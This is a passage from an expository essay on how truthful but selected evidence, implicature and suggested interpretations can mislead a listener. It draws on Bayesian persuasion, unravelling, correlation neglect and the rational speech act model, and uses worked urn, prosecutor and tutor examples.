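The obvious reply is that she should condition on the fact that the wall looks red, which would leave her at 99%. But Das is addressing philosophers who hold that perception can give us facts about the wall as evidence. Some of them would answer that evidence is never false, so he gives a second example. There is a 99% chance that a wall is red and made of sandalwood, a 0.5% chance that it is white sandalwood under a red light, and a 0.5% chance that it is red but made of ordinary wood with perfume on it. If the wall is white, she learns only that it is sandalwood, and if it is ordinary wood, she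 learns only that it is red. Otherwise she learns both. Everything she learns is true, yet her confidence that the wall is both red and sandalwood rises in every case, from 99% to either about 99.5% or 100%. Her expected squared error on that question is almost unchanged, but Das can again construct a bet that she would do better to decide on before looking.

Das also discusses a case from Timothy Williamson in which looking is certain to mislead. A person looks at a clock with an unmarked dial and can place the minute hand only to within a minute either way. If the hand is at 53, her evidence rules out everything except 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. If she started at 50% on whether the number was odd or even, she now gives the true answer a probability of only one third. The same happens wherever the hand points. The example depends on her not knowing exactly what her evidence is,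 because if she knew that it left only 52 to 54, she could work out that the hand was at 53. Das notes that some philosophers reject the margin-of-error principle behind the example.

These objections don't apply to the urn example, where the listener can see which ball the speaker has shown her. They matter more when a customer can't tell a genuine letter from a forgery or isn't sure what the agent has just implied.

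Other work varies the way a listener holds or uses her beliefs. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends Good's result to people who learn things without becoming certain of them. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) considers people with imprecise probabilities, such as "between 30% and 60%", and defends decision theories that allow them to avoid free evidence.

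### When the informed listener ends up worse off

Suppose all the assumptions hold, the speaker has drawn ten balls from a yellow urn, and one of them is an A. The listener sees the A and raises her probability of red to 60.5%. Her squared error rises from 0.250 to 0.366, so the A has misled her in the accuracy sense. This happens with 65% of yellow urns. She has made no mistake, and she would react the same way if she saw the A again.

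Averaged over all yellow urns, including those where the speaker can't find an A, the listener's squared error falls to 0.238. With two states and even starting odds, the average squared error can't rise in either state. It can rise when the starting odds are uneven, as it did with the surveyor's reports on dry flats.

### Can the speaker gain by staying silent?

So far the speaker has always shown a ball. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied speakers who must tell the truth but may leave things out. They showed that such a speaker can't hide bad evidence from a listener who knows it exists.

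Suppose the speaker draws one ball and may show it or stay silent, and the listener knows this. If every speaker stayed silent, her probability of red would remain at 50%. A speaker with an A would do better to show it, which would raise her probability to 82%. But once speakers with an A show it, silence means a B, C or D and lowers her probability to 38%. Showing a B would move her to 56%, so speakers with a B show it too. Silence now means a C or D and leaves her at 30%, while showing a C would leave her at 44%. So speakers with a C also show it, and silence can only mean a D. Economists call this unravelling. The listener's average squared error is then 0.193, the same as if the law required every speaker to show the ball.

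Similarly, if every customer knew that the agent had asked the last tenant why he left, an agent who didn't mention the reason would give away that it was a bad one.

Unravelling stops if the speaker may have no evidence. Economists have built models of this kind since Dye's in 1985. Suppose that half of all speakers have no ball to show. A listener who meets silence can't tell whether the speaker has a D or nothing, so she puts the probability of a red urn at 43%. A speaker with a C still shows it, because that raises the probability to 44%, but a speaker with a D now hides it, because showing it would lower the probability to 18%. Speakers who have a red urn but no ball are worse off, because their silence lowers the listener's probability of a red urn from 50% to 43% even though they are hiding nothing.

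Unravelling is also incomplete if the speaker can show only some of the evidence. When the speaker has ten balls and can show one, the listener's suspicion of anything less pushes the speaker to show the best ball, but no message can reveal the other nine. Farina and colleagues therefore think that laws requiring people to disclose a fixed number of items do little when there are many more to choose from. Speakers would show that many anyway, because showing fewer would look bad. (When speakers can show everything, those in laboratories still conceal more than the theory predicts.)

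### The prosecutor and the judge

A speaker can also influence an informed listener by choosing what evidence to create. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict as many defendants as possible. He designs the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, before he knows the results, and the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and that 30% of defendants are guilty. She convicts anyone at least as likely to be guilty as innocent.

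The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts the 30% who are guilty if he runs a perfect investigation. Out of 100 defendants, his best investigation incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent, and clears the rest. The judge knows this, so she gives each of the 60 incriminated defendants a 50% chance of being guilty and convicts them all.

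| For every 100 defendants | No investigation | The prosecutor's choice | A perfect investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Judge's average squared error | 0.210 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Her squared error about the innocent | 0.090 | 0.107 | 0 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor only by requiring the judge's beliefs to average out to her prior. Here she ends up 50% sure of guilt 60% of the time and 0% sure 40% of the time, which averages to her prior of 30%. The prosecutor gains because she would have acquitted at 30% anyway, so he loses nothing when her belief falls to 0% and wins a conviction when it rises to 50%.

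The prosecutor wouldn't gain by hiding results either. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that letting him conceal what he finds doesn't change the possible outcomes, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify whatever he shows her. If he said nothing, she would conclude that the investigation had cleared the defendant, as in unravelling.

The investigation improves the judge's beliefs but not her verdicts. She is wrong about 30 people in 100 with or without it, but with it her mistakes are convictions of innocent people. They have the strongest complaint, and the fact that her beliefs are more accurate on average doesn't answer it. The judge can't say that the prosecutor made her beliefs worse overall. She can still object that he avoided an investigation that would have revealed the truth, although many philosophers would call that keeping her in the dark rather than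 misleading her.

In the urn example, a listener who plays many rounds with the same speaker gains overall, even though an A sometimes misleads her. If each round has a different listener, those who see an A from a yellow urn are worse off, and other people get the benefit. The theorem is therefore a good defence of a speaker's policy towards a regular audience, but a weaker one towards someone who hears the speaker only once.

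### The firefly

A predatory female firefly that copies another species' mating flash to lure and eat its males still seems deceptive after the males have adjusted to the copying, though Fallis and Lewis deny that she is. The forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives an example in which a patch of forest contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing with probability 1/2. While only mates flash, a male that sees a flash can be certain of finding a mate. The first predator to copy the signal therefore misleads him as badly as possible, because he gives zero probability to a predator being there. Once males have adjusted to predators that always flash, a flash raises their probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. If a predator is there, the male's probability for the truth has doubled, and both his log score and his Brier score have improved.

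This conclusion depends on how often predators flash. If fewer than 40% of them do, a flash lowers the probability of a predator, even for a male that has adjusted perfectly. Fallis and Lewis accept that signals can still mislead a receiver who has adjusted. In one version of their game about terrestrial and amphibious females, an amphibious female sometimes sends the signal that terrestrial females usually send. The male responds in the best way to the females' whole strategy, yet the probability he assigns to the truth falls from 1/3 to 2/9. So adjustment alone can't justify their claim about the firefly.

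The answer also depends on which belief we score. In a comment on the post, a reader points out that the flash improves the male's belief about predators but worsens his belief about mates, and that he comes closer because of the worsened belief. If a predator is present and we ask only whether there is a mate, his probability for the wrong answer rises from 1/3 to 2/3, which gives him a worse score under every proper scoring rule.

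Another commenter imagines a population of 49% honest good people, 49% honest evil people and 2% evil liars. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, his answer raises your probability of the truth from 2% to 4%, but it also raises your probability that he is good from 49% to 96%. Your log score improves, while your Brier score worsens from 1.44 to 1.85. The firefly example would give the same figures if 49% of patches held a mate, 2% a predator and 49% nothing.

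Fallis and Lewis say that nothing in their paper depends on the choice between the two scores, but they assume that all states start out equally likely. When predators are this rare, whether the flash misleads an adjusted male depends on which score is used. They could reply that the Brier score is at fault, as they did about the detective, but then their conclusion about the firefly would depend on that argument.

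Some writers object to using accuracy at all. Peter Godfrey-Smith calls a signal deceptive if using it that way more often would undermine the arrangement between senders and receivers. The predator's flash seems to qualify, because if enough predators copied the signal, males would do better to ignore it. Fallis and Lewis reply that the test also counts harmless signals as deceptive, including one in their amphibious example that raises the male's probability for the truth from 1/3 to 7/9.

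*Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!* describes an account by Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett in which a signal gets its meaning from the situations where sender and receiver want the same thing. Males and mates both benefit when the male finds the mate, so the flash means that a mate is here, and a predator that sends it sends a false signal. This explains why the flash still seems deceptive after the males have adjusted. But the account is about the signal's meaning, so it doesn't show that an adjusted male's beliefs have become less accurate.

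## What happens when the listener updates in the wrong way?

A listener who misjudges how a speaker chose the evidence can become less accurate on average, even if everything she hears is true. This can happen if she trusts a selective speaker too much or an honest speaker too little. The proof that a listener's expected accuracy can't fall assumes that she knows the selection rule, so it doesn't apply in either case.

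### A fact and the choice to reveal it

The Monty Hall puzzle is the best-known example of this kind of mistake. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2. Switching wins two times in three, but you would put the chance at 50% if you conditioned only on the fact that the car isn't behind door 3. The host's choice of door is also evidence, because he never opens your door or the one with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open either of the others, and we assume he tosses a coin. He is therefore twice as likely to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2 as he is if it is behind door 1.

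The passer-by in the shell game also saw that one of three places was empty, and he was right to give the other two 50% each. But he had chosen the empty cup himself, without knowing where the ball was. A contestant who reasons as he did still improves his Brier score from 0.667 to 0.500, but one who allows for the host's choice averages 0.444.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, explain such puzzles by distinguishing two sets of possibilities. The "naive space" contains only the possible states of the world, such as the three positions of the car. The "sophisticated space" contains every combination of a state and a message that the speaker might send in it. Conditioning in the sophisticated space gives the right answer, but it requires knowing what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. Conditioning in the naive space gives the same answer if

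P(message U | state w) is the same for every state w in which U is true.

Statisticians call this condition coarsening at random, because a message that reports only part of the truth is a coarse version of it. When it holds, the speaker's choice to send U isn't evidence for any of the remaining states over another, so the listener learns only that U is true.

The condition can fail whatever the speaker does. In another puzzle that Grünwald and Halpern discuss, a jailer knows which two of three prisoners will be executed, and prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will die. Naive conditioning would lower a's chance of execution from 2/3 to 1/2 whichever name he hears, as if asking alone improved his prospects. For 1/2 to be right when the jailer names b, the jailer must name b whenever he truthfully can. But then he would name c only if b were going to live, and a would know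 from that answer that he will die, so no policy makes naive conditioning right for both answers.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is certain to hold only if the possible messages never overlap, as when a form asks for someone's decade of birth. It can also hold if the speaker decides what to report on without regard to the truth, for example by tossing a coin to choose between a flat's roof and its plumbing. The listener can't test for it by counting messages, because Gill, van der Laan and Robins proved in 1997 that some selection rule satisfying the condition would produce any message frequencies she might observe. Grünwald and Halpern add that such a rule may fit only if she rules out states she had good reason to think possible.

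In the urn example we can calculate how badly the condition fails. Suppose the speaker draws ten balls and shows the best one, choosing at random if there is a tie, and the listener sees that the seventh ball is an A. If the listener had picked the seventh ball herself, the likelihood ratio of 4.5 would be right. But when the seventh ball is an A, the speaker shows it 65% of the time if the urn is yellow and only 22% of the time if it is red, because ten balls from a red urn usually include several other As. Multiplying 4.5 by 0.22/0.65 gives about 1.53, which is the informed listener's ratio.

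### When the listener doesn't know the selection rule

Sometimes a listener knows that the speaker had a choice but has no idea how the speaker made it. *Robust Probability Updating* (van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues, 2015) gives a method for this situation. In its first example, someone rolls a fair die and says truthfully that the result is between 1 and 4. The speaker's only other option was to say that it is between 3 and 6. Naive conditioning gives each of the four remaining numbers a probability of 1/4. But if the speaker tosses a coin to choose whenever both statements are true, the right probability for a 3 is 1/6, because the speaker makes the other statement for half of all 3s.

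van Ommen and colleagues recommend choosing probabilities as if the speaker were trying to make the listener's expected score as bad as possible. For the die and the log score, this means giving 1 and 2 a probability of 1/3 each, and 3 and 4 a probability of 1/6 each. If she hears the other statement, 3 and 4 still get 1/6 each, and 5 and 6 get 1/3. Since she gives a 3 the same probability either way, the speaker can't affect her score by choosing what to say about it. Her average log score is 1.330 whatever the selection rule, compared with 1.386 for naive conditioning and 1.792 for hearing nothing.

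A cautious listener does worse than she needs to if she could have found out more. A listener who knew that the speaker always says "between 1 and 4" when it is true would average 1.155. The cautious answer can also depend on the scoring rule. In Monty Hall, it is 1/3 for your own door and 2/3 for the other under both the Brier and log scores, but van Ommen and colleagues show that the two scores lead to different probabilities in some very similar games.

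### The listener who takes evidence at face value

A face-value listener treats the ball she sees as if the speaker had picked it at random. Her probability for red is therefore 81.8% after an A, 55.6% after a B, 44.4% after a C and 18.2% after a D, however many balls the speaker drew. As before, we measure her accuracy by squared error, which is 0.250 if she hears nothing.

If the speaker shows the best of ten balls, the listener's average error rises to 0.287. Her error averages only 0.033 when the urn is red, because she nearly always sees an A, but 0.540 when it is yellow. If the speaker shows the best of fifty, her overall average error is 0.350. She still does better than if she had heard nothing when the speaker has five balls to choose from, but slightly worse when the speaker has six.

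With ten balls, the listener does worse than if she had heard nothing, but only because she takes every letter at face value. If she took just an A at face value and interpreted a B, C or D correctly, she would average 0.236, which is better than hearing nothing. If she interpreted an A correctly but took the other letters at face value, she would average 0.249, which is still no worse than hearing nothing. A B, for example, would then make her slightly more confident of red, when it should all but rule red out.

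The customer in the estate agent's office could make the same mistake with a lukewarm letter. If the best of twenty letters says only that the flat was adequate, the other nineteen are probably worse, but she may take it as mild praise. With fifty balls, speakers so rarely have to show a B that interpreting it correctly makes almost no difference. The average error is 0.350 either way, and nearly all the harm occurs when the speaker shows an A.

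### The listener who is too suspicious

Suppose that an honest speaker shows one ball picked at random, but the listener believes it is the best of fifty. Seeing an A hardly changes her belief about the urn, and seeing anything else convinces her that the urn is yellow.

In a red urn, 55% of the balls are not As, and seeing one of these makes her almost certain of the wrong colour. Her average error is 0.662 when the urn is red and 0.025 when it is yellow, or 0.344 overall. Whether or not the honest speaker is to blame for it, he has lowered her expected accuracy almost as much as the most selective speaker lowered the face-value listener's. Her log score is even worse, averaging about 11 compared with 0.69 for hearing nothing, because she gives the truth almost no probability when she is wrong.

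Milder suspicion also makes her less accurate. Her average error is 0.249 if she thinks the honest speaker's ball is the best of three, and 0.275 if she thinks it is the best of four. The cautious listener in the die example didn't know the selection rule and chose probabilities that would do reasonably well under any possible rule, whereas the suspicious listener is confident in one particular rule that is wrong.

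### Giving evidence the wrong weight

A listener can also understand how the speaker chose the evidence but give it too much or too little weight. de Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study how mistakes in probabilistic inference affect persuasion. The most common way to represent such mistakes, they say, is a formula that Grether used in 1980:

ln(posterior odds) = α × ln(prior odds) + β × ln(likelihood ratio)

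Bayes' rule is the case where α and β are both 1. A listener with β below 1 underreacts to evidence, and one with β above 1 overreacts. A listener with α below 1 gives too little weight to what she knew beforehand, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In the urn example α makes no difference, because the prior odds are even and their logarithm is zero.

Suppose a face-value listener gives evidence half its proper weight, so that β is 0.5. An A now moves her belief to only 68%. If the speaker shows the best of fifty, her average error falls from 0.350 to 0.282. Underweighting the evidence partly offsets her failure to account for selection, because a selected A deserves much less weight than a random one.

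If she overreacts instead, and counts one honestly chosen ball three times, an A moves her belief to 98.9%, and her average error rises from 0.193 to 0.214. That error is still smaller than if she had heard nothing, and it stays smaller until she counts the ball eight times.

| Listener | One random ball | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ball | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Informed | 0.193 | 0.198 | 0.249 |
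| Face-value | 0.193 | 0.287 | 0.350 |
| Takes an A at face value, interprets B, C and D correctly | 0.193 | 0.236 | 0.350 |
| Believes every ball is the best of 50 | 0.344 | 0.207 | 0.249 |
| Face-value, with half weight on evidence | 0.204 | 0.250 | 0.282 |
| Face-value, with triple weight on evidence | 0.214 | 0.391 | 0.488 |

Underreacting raises the face-value listener's error by 0.011 when the speaker is honest, the smallest increase of any protection in the table, and lowers it by 0.069 when the speaker is the most selective. Suspicion works better against selective speakers, and a listener who greatly overestimates the selection does almost as well as the informed listener when the speaker really has ten balls. But suspicion greatly increases error when the speaker is honest. Suppose half of all speakers show a random ball, the other half show the best of fifty, and the listener can't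 tell them apart. The suspicious listener then has an average error of 0.296, the face-value listener 0.272, and the listener who gives evidence half weight 0.243. A Bayesian who knew the mixture would average 0.232.

Underreacting is fairly safe because it can't raise a listener's average squared error. Suppose her new belief lies between her old belief and the correct Bayesian one. Squared error is convex, so the error of a blend of two beliefs is never more than the same blend of their errors. Her average error therefore can't exceed a blend of the average errors of the old belief and the Bayesian one. Since the Bayesian belief's average error is no higher than the old belief's, hers can't be higher either. The same argument works for the log score.

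A listener who neglects base rates has no such protection. In the earlier example, a surveyor reports honestly on flats, 80% of which are dry. The customer's average squared error is 0.160 before the report and falls to 0.150 afterwards if she follows Bayes' rule. If she gives her prior half its proper weight (α = 0.5), a green report leaves her at 82% instead of 90%, and an amber one at 54% instead of 70%. Her average squared error then rises to 0.166, which is worse than if she had received no report. Under the same formula, even a blank report, with a likelihood ratio of 1, would lower her confidence from 80% to 67%.

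### When the speaker knows the listener's bias

So far we have kept the speaker's policy fixed, but a speaker who knows how the listener updates can adapt. Suppose the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example knows that the judge gives evidence the wrong weight. He still incriminates all 30 guilty defendants in every 100, along with as many innocent ones as he can while keeping the judge at least 50% sure that an incriminated defendant is guilty.

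| Judge | Likelihood ratio she needs | Convictions per 100 | Innocent people convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.33 | 60 | 30 |
| Half weight on evidence | 5.44 | 43 | 13 |
| Double weight on evidence | 1.53 | 76 | 46 |
| Half weight on her prior | 1.53 | 76 | 46 |

The prosecutor has to run a better investigation if the judge underreacts to evidence, but he can run a worse one if she overreacts or neglects how rare guilt is. A judge who underreacts too much, however, acquits everyone. De Clippel and Zhang discuss a "conservative Bayesian", whose new belief lies a fixed fraction of the way from her old belief to the correct one. If that fraction is a quarter, conclusive proof of guilt raises the judge's probability of guilt from 30% to only 47.5%, which is too low to convict.

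The prosecutor might get round this by presenting the proof twice. If the judge treats 47.5% as her new starting point and again moves a quarter of the way to certainty, she reaches 60.6% and convicts. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) find that speakers can often do better with a conservative Bayesian by giving information in stages, although this never helps with an ordinary Bayesian.

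The order of the evidence matters too. Suppose a listener starts at 50%, moves only halfway to the Bayesian answer each time, and hears two pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 4 and 1/4. A Bayesian would end back at 50%, but this listener ends at 48% if she hears the favourable piece first and 52% if she hears it last.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that a large class of updating rules cannot be ranked by how easily they let a speaker get what he wants. For any two different rules in the class, the speaker prefers the first in some situation and the second in another. The class consists of rules under which the listener's belief depends only on her prior and the correct Bayesian belief, and different correct beliefs always lead her to different beliefs. It includes Bayes' rule, the Grether formula and most forms of conservative Bayesian updating.

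One example shows how a speaker can prefer a listener who underreacts to evidence. A manager must decide whether to start a risky project and, if so, whether Abe or Bob should run it. Abe investigates its prospects and wants it to go ahead only if it is good and he gets the job. Bob magnifies both gains and losses, so the manager will choose him if she is more than 80% confident that the project is good. Abe therefore has to keep his good news weak enough to leave her at 80%. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way from her prior belief to the Bayesian one, he can give her evidence that justifies 83% and still leave her at 80%. Fewer bad projects then go ahead, and Abe's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.30.

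A bias can benefit the listener as well. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that decides what a customer learns about a product's value to her. Suppose that value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she can get 0.6 by spending her money elsewhere. If she is a Bayesian, the firm recommends the product whenever its value is above 0.2. A recommended product is then worth 0.6 on average, so she buys it but gains nothing over the alternative.

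Now suppose she is prejudiced against the product and always marks down its expected value by a quarter. To persuade her to buy, the firm must limit its recommendations to cases where the value is above 0.6. The average value in those cases is 0.8, which she marks down to 0.6. She then buys exactly when she should, and her average payoff rises to 0.68. Her estimates of the product's value are even slightly more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.0427 instead of 0.0433, because the better information more than offsets her prejudice. But if she marked products down by more than 40%, she would never buy one.

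### Counting the same evidence more than once

A listener may count one ball three times because she overreacts to it or because she thinks she has seen three separate balls. The second mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating pieces of evidence as independent when they aren't. For example, the customer might read the same tenant's praise on three websites and count it as praise from three tenants. De Clippel and Zhang point out that for exact copies, correlation neglect is equivalent to the Grether formula with α equal to 1 and β equal to the number of copies.

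A speaker can do worse than use exact copies. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that a speaker with enough sources can lead such a listener to almost any belief in any state of the world. Their listener understands each source correctly on its own and is wrong only about how the sources are related. In one example, the speaker wants the listener to believe a claim when it is false and disbelieve it when it is true.

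Suppose the claim is equally likely to be true or false. The speaker designs ten tests whose results are related and reports every result truthfully. If the claim is true, all ten tests support it one time in three, and exactly four support it otherwise. If the claim is false, all ten tests oppose it one time in three, and exactly four oppose it otherwise. Each test is therefore right 60% of the time, as the listener believes.

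When the claim is true, four of the ten tests support it and six count against it two times out of three. The listener treats the results as independent, so she multiplies four ratios of 1.5 and six of 1/1.5 and gets 0.44, which leaves her 31% confident in the claim. Her average squared error is 0.320, compared with 0.250 if she had heard nothing. Someone who knew how the tests were related would have an error of zero, because four or ten supporting results occur only if the claim is true, and none or six only if it is false.

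Levy and colleagues compare this with what the speaker could do using fewer tests. With one test, the speaker can leave the listener at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer only a third of the time. Two identical tests raise this to 41%, but more copies can never raise it above half. A result that points towards the claim must be more common when the claim is true, or the listener wouldn't count it as evidence. To go beyond half, the speaker needs results that partly contradict each other, such as the six against four. A speaker who wants the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is can rely on copies of one test.

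A listener with correlation neglect needs a different remedy from one who underreacts. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* points out that she interprets a single piece of evidence correctly and isn't affected by the order of the evidence. She needs to find out where each piece came from. Giving every item less weight would reduce the effect of copies, but the speaker could compensate by adding more. Levy and colleagues describe their result as a worst case, since their speaker can coordinate any number of sources and their listener doesn't suspect any connection between them.

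### Supplying an interpretation

A speaker may be able to mislead a listener who already has all the evidence by suggesting an interpretation of it. For example, an estate agent might say that prices in a neighbourhood are high because of the schools. Customers may already know about the prices and the schools, but the agent supplies a connection between them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their account, a "model" is an interpretation that assigns a probability to the data in each possible state, and a listener adopts whichever model on offer makes the data most likely, given her prior.

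Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor wants to predict whether the sixth will succeed. She first assumes that every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely and, correctly, that the same rate applies to all the companies. Based on all five results, she gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur then suggests that things changed after the second failure, so that only the last three companies are relevant, which raises her estimate to 80%.

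The probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1/60 if the success rate stayed the same, and 1/12 if it changed after the second company. By the investor's test, the entrepreneur's false story is therefore five times better than the true one. But the entrepreneur chose where to put the break after seeing the results, and the investor doesn't allow for this. Her mistake resembles the face-value listener's, except that she ignores the selection of a story rather than a ball.

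She would be better protected if she also had a prior over the stories. Suppose she was initially 90% sure that the rate never changed, and divided the other 10% equally among the four places where a single break could occur. If she updated her probabilities for all five stories by Bayes' rule and averaged their predictions, she would reach 61%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results stay qualitatively the same when listeners average over models.

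The test does limit what a speaker can achieve. A speaker's model must make the data at least as likely as the listener's existing model does. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a claim can't be more than the prior divided by the probability of the data under the model, because P(data | claim) can't be more than 1. So if the data were already likely under the listener's model, the speaker has little room to change her mind. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's example, nobody can use one made free throw to persuade a basketball fan that a player is the next LeBron James. If the fan thinks players make 75% of their free throws, no model that passes the test can raise her probability for that claim by more than a third of its prior value.

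The entrepreneur's record had a probability of only 1/60, so the same limit allows a sixtyfold increase and rules out very little. A longer record would have an even lower probability and more places to put a break. More data can therefore leave a listener more open to persuasion, as long as the data allow more than one interpretation. Telling her the true model doesn't always help either. When outcomes are very random, as in financial markets, the true model doesn't make any particular history likely, and a false story based on an apparent pattern will often fit better.

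Competition between speakers doesn't necessarily lead listeners to the truth. It favours stories that make the data seem unsurprising, and unsurprising data give people little reason to change their minds. A speaker who wants listeners to have accurate beliefs may even do better with a false story that leads to those beliefs than with the true story, because a rival could tell one that fits the data better than the true story does.

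In an *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion on the listener's payoff into the effect of replacing her existing model with the true one and the effect of then replacing the true model with the speaker's. On average, the first effect can't be negative and the second can't be positive. A listener who starts with a bad model may therefore benefit from a speaker's self-serving story, but one who already has the right model, like the investor, can't expect to gain by switching.

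*Causal Persuasion* (2026) applies a similar idea to beliefs about cause and effect. A speaker wants someone to believe that two things are correlated only because of common causes, although one actually affects the other. The speaker can never prove this conclusively and so can't persuade a sophisticated listener, but can sometimes persuade a naive one. If another link in her causal picture is wrong, the speaker may be able to refute it and offer a new picture that fits the evidence but leaves out the real effect. The paper calls this "persuasion by nitpicking". The listener is right to drop the refuted link, but she also gives up a true belief that the speaker hasn't refuted.

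## When does what a statement suggests mislead, though what it says is true?

A true statement can suggest something false when the listener thinks the speaker is being more helpful than he is. She notices that he could have said something stronger, assumes he would have if it were true, and concludes that it is false. Unlike many of the listeners in the last section, who went wrong because they ignored how the speaker chose what to say, she thinks carefully about his choice, and a speaker who knows this can use it to mislead her.

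### Grice's account

The philosopher Paul Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity in which people follow maxims. They don't say what they believe to be false (the maxim of quality), and they say as much as the listener needs (the first maxim of quantity).

Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, give the example of someone who admits, "I used some of your new shampoo." The owner of the shampoo would rather know whether it is all gone, and the speaker must know the answer. A cooperative speaker who had used it all would say so, so she concludes that some is left. But the sentence is also true if the bottle is empty, because anyone who has used all of the shampoo has used some of it.

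The listener's conclusion depends on what she assumes about the speaker. If she thought he didn't know how much was left, she could infer nothing about "all" from his "some". He could also openly refuse to cooperate by saying "I can't tell you that", and she would know not to expect a full answer. To mislead her, he has to break the maxim of quantity while she believes he is following it, as a liar does with the maxim of quality.

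Other expressions also suggest more than they state. "I have three cats" suggests that the speaker doesn't have four. "I bought a present for Laurel" suggests that the speaker bought nothing for Hardy, but only if the listener was expecting presents for both. Linguists call this last implicature ad hoc because it depends on a comparison that the context supplies, whereas "some" and "all" belong to a scale that every speaker of the language knows.

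### The rational speech act model

The rational speech act model turns Grice's account into a calculation. Suppose a parent asks a tutor how a class did in a mock exam. She thinks it equally likely that none of the pupils passed, that some but not all did, and that all did. The tutor can answer "none", "some" or "all", but his answer must be true. All the pupils passed, but the tutor sells revision courses, so he answers "some".

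The model starts with a literal listener, who only rules out the states in which the message would be false. On hearing "some", this listener rules out "none passed" and gives the other two states a probability of 1/2 each.

Next comes a speaker who wants this literal listener to believe the truth. He chooses each message with a probability proportional to

L₀(true state | message)^α

where L₀ is the literal listener's probability and α is a rationality parameter. At α = 0 he picks at random among the true messages, and at high values he nearly always picks the most informative one. Let α be 1. If everyone passed, "all" would give the literal listener a probability of 1 for the truth and "some" would give her 1/2, so he says "all" two-thirds of the time and "some" one-third of the time. If only some passed, he always says "some", because nothing else is true.

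The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that she is hearing this speaker:

L₁(state | message) ∝ P(state) × S(message | state)

Here S is the probability that the speaker chooses the message. He is three times as likely to say "some" if only some passed as if all did, so the listener assigns a probability of 3/4 to only some having passed and 1/4 to all having passed.

| Parent's beliefs when all passed | None | Some but not all | All | Brier score | Log score |
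|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tutor answers | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| Literal listener after "some" | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Pragmatic listener after "some" | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1.125 | 1.386 |

By both scores, the tutor's answer has informed the literal listener and misled the pragmatic one. More reasoning misleads the pragmatic listener further. If she imagines a speaker who expects her to reason pragmatically, her probability that everyone passed falls to 1/6, and another round lowers it to 1/8. Raising α also lowers her probability for the truth. Without these extra rounds, that probability is 1/(2 + 2^α), which is below the 1/3 she started with whenever α is positive.

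She isn't reasoning badly, though. She is the informed listener for a cooperative speaker, as defined earlier, and if the tutor were one, her average Brier score over the three states would be 0.167, compared with 0.222 for the literal listener. But this tutor says "some" whenever it is true, so she has the wrong selection rule for him. Her average with him is 0.417, and the literal listener's is 0.333. The literal listener does better only because ruling out false states happens to be the correct way to update on a speaker who never says "all".

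Even a helpful speaker can mislead the listener by accident. With α at 1, he says "some" a third of the time when everyone passed, perhaps from carelessness. When he does, she is as wrong as she is with the tutor.

A listener may also reach the conclusion a statement suggests without anything like this calculation. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which may be true but is absurd to assert. The models mostly recognised that the sentences were odd, and most accepted them more readily when the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet. But when the models were asked separately what they would say in each situation and which situations they would infer from each sentence, their answers didn't match. In their written reasoning, they tended to apply a remembered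 rule about this paradox. A listener who has learned as a rule that "some" means "not all" could be misled in the same way as one who works it out, and might find it harder to adjust when the speaker has a motive to mislead.

### The listener who suspects a motive

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, extend the model to speakers who want to persuade. Their speaker values a message by

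ln L₀(true state | message) + β × ln L₀(desired belief | message)

where β is the strength of the wish to persuade. At β = 0 he is the helpful speaker again.

The tutor wants the parent to believe that not everyone passed. If he said "all", she would give that belief a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a tutor with any positive β never says "all". If everyone passed, he always says "some". A parent who knows this and hears "some" gives a probability of 1/2 to everyone having passed, so her extra step of reasoning brings her back to the literal listener's estimate.

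In practice she may only half suspect him. If she thinks he is as likely to have this motive as to be the helpful speaker, she ends up giving the truth a 40% chance. Her log score improves from 1.099 to 0.916, but her Brier score worsens from 0.667 to 0.720, as the detective's did when she cleared Harry. By the log score, "some" misleads her only if she puts the chance of a motive below 25%. By the Brier score, that threshold is about 60%.

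As with the urn, suspicion makes the listener less accurate when the speaker is honest. If only some pupils passed and a helpful tutor says so, the fully suspicious parent gives the truth a probability of 1/2, while the trusting one gives it 3/4.

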